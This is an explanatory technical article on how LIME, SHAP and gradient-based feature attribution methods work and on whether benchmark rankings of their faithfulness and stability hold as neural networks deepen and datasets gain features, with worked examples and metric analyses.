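# Do rankings of LIME, SHAP and gradient-based explainers hold as neural networks deepen and datasets gain features?

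## What do LIME, SHAP and gradient-based explainers compute?

A post-hoc explainer takes a trained machine-learning model and estimates how much each input feature mattered to one of its predictions. LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods are among the best known. Benchmarks rank explainers mainly on faithfulness (how well the explanation reflects what the model computes) and stability (how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the method is run again). Each ranking comes from particular models and datasets, so it may not hold for a deeper network or for data with more features. Judging whether it does starts with knowing what each explainer computes. They do not all compute the same quantity, so two of them can put the same features in opposite orders without either being wrong.

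### Tabular data, networks and attributions

Tabular data has one row per case and one column per feature. In a table of loan applicants, the features might be income, age and type of housing. A network accepts only numbers, so data preparation usually replaces a categorical column with a column of zeros and ones for each category. The dimensionality of a dataset, d, is the number of features the model receives after this encoding, which can be much larger than the number in the original table. *OpenXAI* (Chirag Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of explainers on tabular data, lists the German Credit dataset with 20 features, which become 60 after encoding.

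A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network of fully connected layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With L hidden layers, the network computes

h⁽¹⁾ = ReLU(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾), h⁽²⁾ = ReLU(W⁽²⁾h⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾), …, f(x) = w · h⁽ᴸ⁾ + b,

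and a classifier then squeezes the score f(x) into a probability. The depth of the network is L, the number of hidden layers. Logistic regression has none: it takes one weighted sum of the features and squeezes that. The OpenXAI networks have a depth of two, with 100 units in each hidden layer.

An attribution is the list of scores φ₁, …, φ_d, one per feature, that an explainer gives for one prediction. Many explainers need a baseline, which is a reference input x′ that stands for the features being absent. Common choices are a row of zeros, the training mean, or a sample of training rows over which the explainer averages. (If the features are standardised, zero and the training mean coincide.) The choice matters even for tiny models. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0,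 0), Integrated Gradients, one of the explainers below, gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

### Explaining by perturbation: LIME and SHAP

LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP treat the model as a black box. They change the input, record the model's predictions, and fit a simple model to the results.

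Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain the prediction for a row x, it

1. generates many perturbed versions z of the row, in the original design by switching a random subset of features off;
2. queries the model for f(z) at each one;
3. weights each version by its closeness to x, with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ the kernel width;
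4. fits a linear model g that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty on complexity, which in practice limits how many features g may use.

The coefficients of g are the attribution. Users can change a setting at each step, and the tabular implementation adds another by sorting continuous features into bins by default. Changing the kernel width σ alone can reorder the features. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained a random forest on a small wine dataset and found that moving σ from its default of 0.75 to 100 rearranged the features, while at 0.1 every coefficient was zero. A kernel that narrow puts almost all the weight on the original row, which leaves too little information from other points to determine a slope.

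SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their actual values and the rest take baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is

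φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over every set S that leaves i out. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already in S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes on arrival, over all possible orders of arrival, and the values of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

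An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ sets, which is hopeless for most datasets. KernelSHAP gets around this with a regression very like LIME's. It samples sets of features, fills in the missing ones from the baseline, queries the model and fits a linear model by weighted least squares. The difference lies in the weights. A set with k features present gets

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is largest for sets that are nearly empty or nearly full, and infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the fit to pass through f(x′) and f(x) exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this kernel, no penalty and all sets included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. LIME's own kernel comes with no such guarantee.

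SHAP also requires choosing how to fill in a missing feature. KernelSHAP normally does this independently of the remaining features, so it queries the model on combinations that may never occur in the data. Conditioning on the remaining features avoids this, but it yields different Shapley values whenever the features depend on one another, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

### Explaining by gradients

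Gradient-based explainers use the network's internals. The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software that trains networks already computes gradients of a loss with respect to the weights, so it can also provide gradients with respect to the input with little extra computation.

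Vanilla Gradients uses these derivatives as the attribution, so it can miss a feature's contribution where the function has saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output.

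Gradients can also jump about over short distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, plotted them for an image classifier along a path so short that the pictures at both ends looked identical, and found large swings. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²).

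Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input range looked best on their images, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged this by eye, so their results are not evidence that the same settings suit a table of loan applicants.

Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also multiplies, but first averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

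IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, Integrated Gradients approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. The line crosses the region where the function rises, so a feature gets credit even if the function is saturated at the input. In the one-feature example, the score is 1. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that theirs was the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that the method is unique under each of four different sets of axioms.

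DeepLIFT, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, runs the network on both the input and the baseline, then passes scores backwards. At each nonlinearity, it replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that DeepLIFT was a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients in most of their tests. DeepExplainer, in the SHAP software library, applies the same idea over a set of background rows to approximate Shapley values.

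### Sensitivity and contribution

Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP measure contribution, or how much of the output a feature's value accounts for relative to a baseline. Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution. They illustrate the difference with a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂, for an investor who puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. The contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first.

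That model is linear. A single ReLU unit is enough to show what nonlinearity adds. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

at the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the output is 4. At the baseline the sum is −1 and the output 0. There are 4 units of output to account for.

*Vanilla Gradients.* The unit is active at the input, so the derivatives are the weights, (1, 2). A small change to x₂ changes the output twice as much as the same change to x₁.

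*Gradient × Input.* Multiplying the gradient by the feature values gives (3 · 1, 1 · 2) = (3, 2). The scores add up to 5, one more than the output, because the method does not account for the stretch near the baseline where the unit is off.

*Integrated Gradients.* On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the point at fraction α is (3α, α), and the sum inside the ReLU is 5α − 1. This is positive once α passes 0.2, so the gradient is (0, 0) for the first fifth of the line and (1, 2) for the other four fifths. The average gradient is (0.8, 1.6), and multiplying its components by the distances 3 and 1 gives (2.4, 1.6).

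*Shapley values.* The output is 0 with both features at baseline, ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 with only x₁ present, ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 with only x₂ present, and 4 with both present. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 2, and adding it second raises the output by 4 − 1 = 3, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. For x₂ the increases are 1 and 4 − 2 = 2, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

Vanilla Gradients ranks x₂ first, and the other three explainers rank x₁ first. Both rankings describe the function correctly. Raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output, while raising x₁ by the same amount adds 0.1. But setting x₁ to zero cuts the output from 4 to 1, while setting x₂ to zero cuts it only to 2.

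In the same example, the usual DeepLIFT rule multiplies each weighted input by 4/5, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. This gives (2.4, 1.6), the same as Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe the SHAP variant of DeepLIFT as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but here it is close to the Shapley values of (2.5, 1.5), not equal to them.

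### Agreement on linear models, and where it ends

For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it over noise or along a line changes nothing. Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad therefore both return the coefficients wᵢ. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all return wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline, and so does Gradient × Input if the baseline is zero. Explainers within each group agree fully, but the two groups need not agree with each other.

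Benchmark results show the same split. For logistic regression on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, OpenXAI compared each explainer's feature ranking with the ranking by the model's coefficients. Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad reached a rank correlation of 1.000, LIME reached 0.946, and SHAP and Gradient × Input both reached 0.291. The coefficients are sensitivities, so the low correlation mostly shows that SHAP and Gradient × Input measure something else. Integrated Gradients also scored 1.000, which its formula would not normally produce because it multiplies each coefficient by that row's distance from the baseline. The benchmark probably scored the averaged gradient without that factor, which makes it a sensitivity too.

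With a nonlinear model, the methods in the contribution group no longer agree with each other either, as the ReLU example shows. Alone, x₁ produces 2 units of output and x₂ produces 1, but together they produce 4. The extra unit exists only because both features are present, and since an attribution has just one number per feature, each method needs a rule for dividing it. Shapley values split it equally, giving x₁ a total of 2.5 and x₂ a total of 1.5. Integrated Gradients gives 0.4 of it to x₁ and 0.6 to x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues found a wider gap for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is always the smaller of the two along the line from the baseline, while Shapley values give each feature ½. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

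Ancona and colleagues studied five attribution methods (Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a related propagation method, and switching off one feature at a time). They proved that adding up a method's scores correctly predicts how much the output drops when features are set to the baseline, for subsets of every size, only if the model behaves linearly. They also proved that all five methods give the same scores in that case. On a very shallow MLP that classified film reviews, the five gave practically the same result because the network had ended up almost linear, which left no meaningful differences to rank them by. Such differences appear only as the learned function becomes less linear, and depth is one of several things that can affect how nonlinear it is.

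### When LIME and SmoothGrad coincide

LIME is harder to place, because it can fall into either group depending on how it perturbs the row. The clearest result concerns a continuous form. Sushant Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define C-LIME, which draws its perturbed rows from a Gaussian distribution centred on x and fits an ordinary least-squares line through the model's outputs. It has no bins, no penalty and no distance weights, since Gaussian samples already cluster around x. They proved that if SmoothGrad uses the same Gaussian, with covariance Σ, the two methods return the same attribution in expectation:

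SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where a is a random draw from N(x, Σ).

The right-hand side is the covariance of inputs and outputs divided by the variance of the inputs, which gives the slopes of a least-squares fit. By Stein's lemma, cov(a, f(a)) equals Σ times the average gradient of f when a is Gaussian. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad.

So C-LIME, which uses no gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages them, estimate the same quantity. With a finite number of samples the two estimates differ, and the number of samples needed for them to agree closely grows with the number of features, d. In experiments on three datasets with between 2 and 15 features, using networks with 10 units per hidden layer, the estimates nearly matched at about 100 perturbations. The theorem holds for any number of features and for any function smooth enough for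 Stein's lemma, including ReLU networks of any depth, so neither depth nor the number of features can make the two methods differ in expectation. If LIME and SmoothGrad swap ranks in a benchmark as a network deepens, the cause must be sampling error, unequal noise settings, or the differences between standard LIME and C-LIME.

Those departures can be large, as the ReLU example shows. With noise of standard deviation 1, the sum inside the ReLU is positive in 96.3 per cent of draws, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give (0.96, 1.93) and rank x₂ first. If LIME instead switches features off, trying all four on/off combinations equally often, with Euclidean distance and no penalty, the fit gives (2 + k, 1 + k), where k = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This ranks x₁ first at every kernel width.

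| Explainer | Attribution for (x₁, x₂) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | (1, 2) | x₂ |
| SmoothGrad, noise 1 | (0.96, 1.93) | x₂ |
| C-LIME, noise 1 | (0.96, 1.93) | x₂ |
| Gradient × Input | (3, 2) | x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | (2.4, 1.6) | x₁ |
| Shapley values | (2.5, 1.5) | x₁ |
| LIME with features switched off | between (2.5, 1.5) and (3, 2) | x₁ |

"LIME" in a results table can therefore mean either a sensitivity or a contribution. The value of 0.946 on HELOC suggests that the OpenXAI version behaves like a sensitivity.

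### What a ranking of explainers is

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that LIME, C-LIME, KernelSHAP, Vanilla Gradients, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and switching off single features all fit a linear model to f near x. The methods differ in what counts as near (Gaussian noise around x, scaled-down copies of x, or copies with features missing) and in whether the linear model is fitted to f's outputs or its gradients. DeepLIFT does not fit this framework. They used the framework to derive a "no free lunch" theorem: however well a linear explanation matches f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance between f and the nearest linear model. No explainer is therefore best everywhere for a nonlinear f. The theorem does not constrain explanations of a linear f, because that distance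 is zero.

A ranking orders several explainers by their scores on one metric, for one model and one dataset. A benchmark team runs every explainer on the same rows (OpenXAI uses the first 1,000 test rows of each dataset), scores each attribution, and sorts the explainers by average score. Published rankings are often based on a further average over datasets or models, so their order may not hold for any single dataset or model.

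People use rankings because explainers disagree and the attributions themselves don't show which explainer to trust. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Han and colleagues note that practitioners faced with such conflicts fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference. A published ranking looks like a better basis for choosing, and it saves a team from testing every method on its own model, usually without a known correct attribution to compare against. But the team is then relying on results from someone else's model. OpenXAI's results come from logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers, on datasets that, apart from German Credit, have between 7 and 23 features.

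## How are faithfulness and stability measured?

Faithfulness metrics compare an attribution either with a known correct one or with how the model's output changes when its input changes. Stability metrics compare attributions from repeated explanations of one row or from rows that barely differ. The choice of metric affects a ranking because many metrics suit one family of explainers better than another. Some metrics also change as the number of features grows, even if every explainer works as well as before.

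### Agreement with a known attribution

Given a correct attribution, the simplest check is how many of the most important features the explainer finds. Let T be the k features with the largest true scores, ignoring sign, and P the explainer's own top k. Then

top-k overlap = |T ∩ P| / k.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. If δᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two lists, and there are no ties,

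ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)),

which runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Benchmarks compute both row by row and average the results. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, adds noise mass, the share of the total attribution that goes to features with no effect on the labels.

The correct attributions against which explainers are scored can be either sensitivities or contributions. OpenXAI's logistic regression coefficients are sensitivities. (The settings that Agarwal and colleagues published confirm that Integrated Gradients ran there without multiplying by the inputs.) Katakam generates data from known formulas and computes contributions by multiplying each formula's gradient by the feature's distance from the training mean. In the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 1), the sensitivities are (1, 2) and the contributions are (3, 2). Vanilla Gradients would score ρ = 1 against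 the sensitivities and −1 against the contributions.

### Does the model use the features that produced the labels?

The coefficients of a logistic regression show how the model uses each feature, but a network with hidden layers has no equivalent coefficients. Benchmarks therefore often judge explanations against the rule that generated the labels, although a trained network may have learned a different rule. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset whose labels depend only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A network can predict well from C and D alone, but an explainer that correctly reports this would get a low score because the benchmark counts only A and B as correct. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same objection for networks that process graphs, and adds that a weak predictor may follow an entirely different rationale.

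Katakam scores only the rows that the network classifies correctly, since the network may have used other features on the rest. This removes some mismatches, but a network can also classify a row correctly using C and D.

OpenXAI addresses this problem with a data generator, SynthGauss, which draws rows from well-separated Gaussian clusters. Features are independent within each cluster. Each cluster has its own weights and its own mask, which selects the features that matter there. The label depends on the weighted sum of the selected features. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate model on such data relies on the same top features as the labelling rule.

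The theorem covers only the most accurate model. OpenXAI's network classifies 90.3 per cent of the synthetic test rows correctly and its logistic regression 81.8 per cent, although the labelling rule has no random noise. If a deeper network learns the rule better or worse than a shallow one, the supposed true explanation will describe one network more accurately than the other, and faithfulness scores can change for that reason alone.

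The clusters can also cause a correct explanation to be penalised. By default there are 20 features and 10 clusters, and the first cluster's centre lies 6 units along feature 1. A network needs feature 1 to recognise that cluster, even if the mask marks it as irrelevant there. Setting feature 1 to zero would move the row out of its cluster, so a contribution explainer could rightly give that feature a large score.

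Adding features also weakens the separation between clusters relative to the spread within them. With d features, two rows from the same cluster typically lie √(2d) apart. At 20 features this distance is 6.3, compared with 10.6 for rows from different clusters. At 60 features the distances are 11.0 and 13.9. Real tables also usually contain correlated features, so doing well on SynthGauss does not show that an explainer can handle them.

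### Testing an attribution on the model

Without a known truth, a benchmark can change some features and check whether the prediction moves as the attribution implies. OpenXAI uses two scores, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant ones (PGU):

PGI(x, k) = E |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ has random noise on the top k features only;

PGU(x, k) = E |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ has random noise on all the other features.

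Here f is the predicted probability. A faithful attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU. OpenXAI scales features from 0 to 1, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes 100 draws, and averages over values of k.

Small noise favours sensitivity explainers. Where f is close to linear around x, its change is the sum of each feature's noise times its derivative, so

PGI ≈ σ · √(2/π) · √( Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ), summed over the top k features.

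The right-hand side contains only derivatives, so Vanilla Gradients gives the ordering that maximises PGI, regardless of how much each feature contributes relative to a baseline.

The Faithfulness Estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, removes features instead of adding noise. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write it as a correlation,

FE = corr( Σ φⱼ over the removed features, f(x) − f(x without them) ),

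taken over many rows, each with its own set of removed features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the same metric for tabular classifiers. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. "Removing" a feature often means setting it to a baseline, and this favours contribution explainers.

The ReLU example shows both effects. With a zero baseline, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2. If FE correlates these drops with the attribution scores, Integrated Gradients, with (2.4, 1.6), gets 1 and Vanilla Gradients, with (1, 2), gets −1. (Two points always give a correlation of 1 or −1, so the example exaggerates the gap.) When PGI is applied to the output with k = 1 and noise of 0.1, Vanilla Gradients scores 0.16 because it ranks x₂ first, while Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ first and scores 0.08. The two metrics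 therefore favour different explainers for the same model and attributions.

Feature Ablation, an extreme case, scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature alone is set to the baseline. If FE also removes one feature at a time within a row and uses the same baseline, the scores equal the drops and the correlation is exactly 1. If FE removes several features together or uses another baseline, the scores and drops are no longer identical, but FE still tests Feature Ablation with nearly the same procedure that produced its scores.

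### Removing features and retraining

A row with features set to a baseline may look like nothing in the training data. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing information or just the strangeness of the row. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate the two:

1. compute an attribution for every training and test row;
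2. replace the top t per cent of features in each row with an uninformative value, such as the mean;
3. train a new model from scratch on the altered data;
4. measure its test accuracy, and repeat for several values of t.

A steeper fall in accuracy means a better explainer, but the size of the fall depends heavily on whether the model is retrained. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in the ImageNet photographs, accuracy dropped from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent without retraining but only to 63.5 per cent with it. They also built a small dataset with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

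Besides taking computing time, ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one the explainer explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is also a problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information has been removed. Encoding a categorical column as zero-one columns creates this redundancy, since the columns always add up to one and a retrained network can work out a missing column from the others. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR, though blurriness is a property of images with no obvious counterpart in a table.

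For tabular data, Katakam averages the attributions over all rows and then replaces the same columns in every row, so the test evaluates one overall ranking of features, not the explanation of each prediction. Katakam's own method, a filtered version of Gradient × Input, had the best Spearman correlation on all three synthetic tasks but came last of five on the Adult Income data under ROAR. That last place means little, because the five areas under the accuracy curve ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401.

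### Stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also proposed an early stability measure, the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over rows x′ close to x with the same predicted class. It depends on the scale of the scores, so it cannot fairly compare explainers whose scores differ in size. It also counts a change against the explainer even if the model itself behaves differently at x′. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replaced it with three relative measures. Relative input stability is

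RIS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε ),

where the inner divisions go feature by feature and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability (RRS) has the same numerator, but divides by the relative change in the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the change in the logits, the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so lower is better.

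Because RIS divides by each score separately, a feature with a score near zero can dominate it. Take the attribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.001) and let every score rise by 0.01. The relative changes are 0.02, 0.03 and 10, and almost all of the total comes from the feature that matters least. The revised OpenXAI divides by the length of the whole attribution instead:

RIS = (‖x‖ / ‖φ(x)‖) · max over x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

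The same example then gives a relative change of 0.03.

The other two measures are hard to compare across depths. RRS requires a choice of layer, and OpenXAI uses the first hidden layer, which is halfway through a network with two hidden layers but near the start of one with eight. The revised ROS uses probabilities instead of logits, so it depends on the model's confidence. The same small change in the logit moves a probability of 0.99 about 25 times less than a probability of 0.5. A more confident network can therefore get a worse ROS than a less confident one even if its attributions change no more.

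Stability scores also depend on the size of the perturbation. OpenXAI's stability tests use noise of 0.00001. An explainer that draws fresh random samples for each row has some sampling error, which does not shrink as x′ approaches x. This error becomes very large when divided by such a short distance, whereas Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients have no sampling error. As expected, OpenXAI's scores for LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad are not far below those of an explainer that assigns scores at random. In the original paper, however, Agarwal and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most stable method on RRS and ROS. The formulas and the settings both differ, so neither difference alone accounts for the reversal.

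Average and maximum sensitivity are simpler. They measure how far an attribution moves when the input moves by a small δ:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over all ‖δ‖ ≤ r;

average sensitivity = the mean of the same quantity over random δ.

"Sensitivity" here means how much the explainer's attributions change when the input changes, not how much the model's output changes. Implementations differ in whether they rescale the result, and without rescaling, an explainer with larger scores looks less stable. An explainer that gave every row the same attribution would look perfectly stable on all these measures, so a stability ranking means little without a faithfulness ranking.

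Another way to measure stability is to run the explainer many times on the same input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times per row and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. They rated how separate two features' distributions are from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and counted the features as separated if the overlap was small. An attribution's k-stability is the largest k for which the top k features are all separated from each other.

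### How the number of features moves a score

Some of these numbers change with d even when the quality of the explainer does not. With k = 3, an explainer that ranks features at random has an expected top-k overlap of 3/d, which is 0.43 with 7 features and 0.05 with 60. An overlap of 0.45 would therefore be close to guessing on the first dataset and very good on the second. Making k a fixed share of d removes this effect. The average Spearman correlation of a random ranking is zero for any d.

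The table applies the same comparison to other metrics. Each row keeps the quality of the explainer fixed.

| Metric | Case | 7 features | 60 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | random ranking | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Noise mass | equal scores for all features, 5 of them relevant | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| PGU, k = 3 | linear output, all weights 1, noise 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| RIS, original | two scores of 0.5 and 0.3, the rest 0.001; each rises by 0.01 as each input changes by 1% | 845 | 983 |
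| RIS, revised | same | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Separation of neighbouring features | scores evenly spaced from 0 to 0.4, run-to-run standard deviation 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

PGU rises because the noise falls on 57 features instead of 4. The original RIS is huge in both columns because of the near-zero scores. The revised RIS avoids that problem but depends more on d in this example, because each extra feature adds to the change in the attribution but adds almost nothing to its length.

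The last row uses a formula that Conti and colleagues derive for normally distributed scores. They also tested the effect on synthetic data with importances confined to the range from 0 to 0.4, and k-stability fell steadily as they added features. With more features in the same range, the scores lie closer together, so the same amount of noise can swap them. The feature ranking does become less stable for anyone who reads it, but this does not mean that the explainer has become noisier.

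A shift in scores can change the ranking of explainers only if it affects some more than others, as can happen with RIS. Adding irrelevant features worsens the score of an explainer whose sampling leaves a small error on each of them, but doesn't affect one that always gives those features the same attribution.

### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how far two orderings of the same n explainers agree. Count the pairs that both orderings put the same way round (C) and the pairs that they put opposite ways round (D). Then

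τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose a shallow network gives the order SmoothGrad, LIME, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, and a deeper one gives LIME, SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients. Of the six pairs of explainers, two switch (SmoothGrad with LIME, and Integrated Gradients with KernelSHAP) and four keep their order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. A single switch between neighbours would give 0.67. With so few explainers, a high tau is weak evidence, because a random ordering has a 4 in 24 chance of reaching 0.67 or more. Tau also ignores the gaps between scores, so a switch between two explainers with nearly equal scores counts as much as any other.

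Tau can also compare two metrics on one network. Guo and colleagues tested eight established explainers on MLPs for two small datasets, NAP (predicting age group from 8 health features) and WCD (classifying wholesale customers from 7 features). They used ten faithfulness metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation (FC) and Monotonicity Correlation (MC). FC is the correlation between the scores an explainer gives to removed features and the drop in the prediction. MC is the correlation between the explainer's feature scores and the variance of the prediction under perturbation. Higher values are better for both.

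| Explainer | NAP, FC | NAP, MC | WCD, FC | WCD, MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | −0.173 | 0.077 | 0.160 | 0.534 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.173 | 0.077 | 0.142 | 0.534 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.175 | −0.033 | 0.184 | 0.666 |
| Gradient SHAP | −0.178 | 0.043 | 0.169 | 0.523 |
| LIME | −0.175 | 0.052 | 0.186 | 0.551 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.180 | 0.531 | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Feature Ablation | −0.173 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.654 |
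| Occlusion | −0.171 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.672 |

On NAP, KernelSHAP ranks last by FC and first by MC. On WCD, it ranks last by both, while LIME falls from first by FC to fourth by MC. If tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement, tau between the two metrics is 0.29 on NAP and 0.39 on WCD. Only the metric differs in each comparison, so a similar tau between a shallow and a deep network would be little evidence of an effect of depth unless both networks were scored with the same metric.

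Feature Ablation does not rank first in either FC column, even though it resembles the metric. This may be because Guo and colleagues define scores as lying between 0 and 1, so the scores cannot represent negative contributions, while a drop in the prediction can be negative.

Some of the differences are probably noise. Occlusion with a window of one feature should do the same as Feature Ablation, yet on NAP the two differ by 0.002 on FC and 0.034 on MC. All eight FC scores on NAP fall within a range of 0.009, so KernelSHAP's last place there could be noise, but its lead of 0.4 on MC is far larger than these gaps. LIME and KernelSHAP used only 10 samples per explanation, which is few for a regression on 7 or 8 features. Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients have identical scores on all ten NAP metrics, which is odd because they compute different quantities. Two of the paper's image tables,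 for different datasets and networks, are identical to the last digit, so at least one contains a copying error.

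## Why might a deeper network reorder the explainers?

Most explainers use only a network's outputs or input gradients, so extra layers affect them only by changing the function the network computes. For the ranking to change, the new function must suit some explainers better than others. The usual suspicion is that deeper networks have gradients that change more abruptly between nearby inputs. That would hurt an explainer that relies on the gradient at a single point more than one that averages over a region.

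### How ReLU layers divide the input space

The unit in the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), switches on at the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, where its gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Every first-layer unit splits the input space in two like this, along a flat boundary. Inside a region where no first-layer unit switches, the second layer receives linear functions of x, so its units also split the region along flat boundaries. The second-layer boundaries bend where they cross a first-layer boundary, because the linear functions change there. Later layers split the regions further in the same way.

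The result is a patchwork of linear pieces. The same units are on throughout a piece, and the gradient there is constant:

∇f(x) = w D⁽ᴸ⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Crossing a boundary changes an entry of some D, and the gradient jumps.

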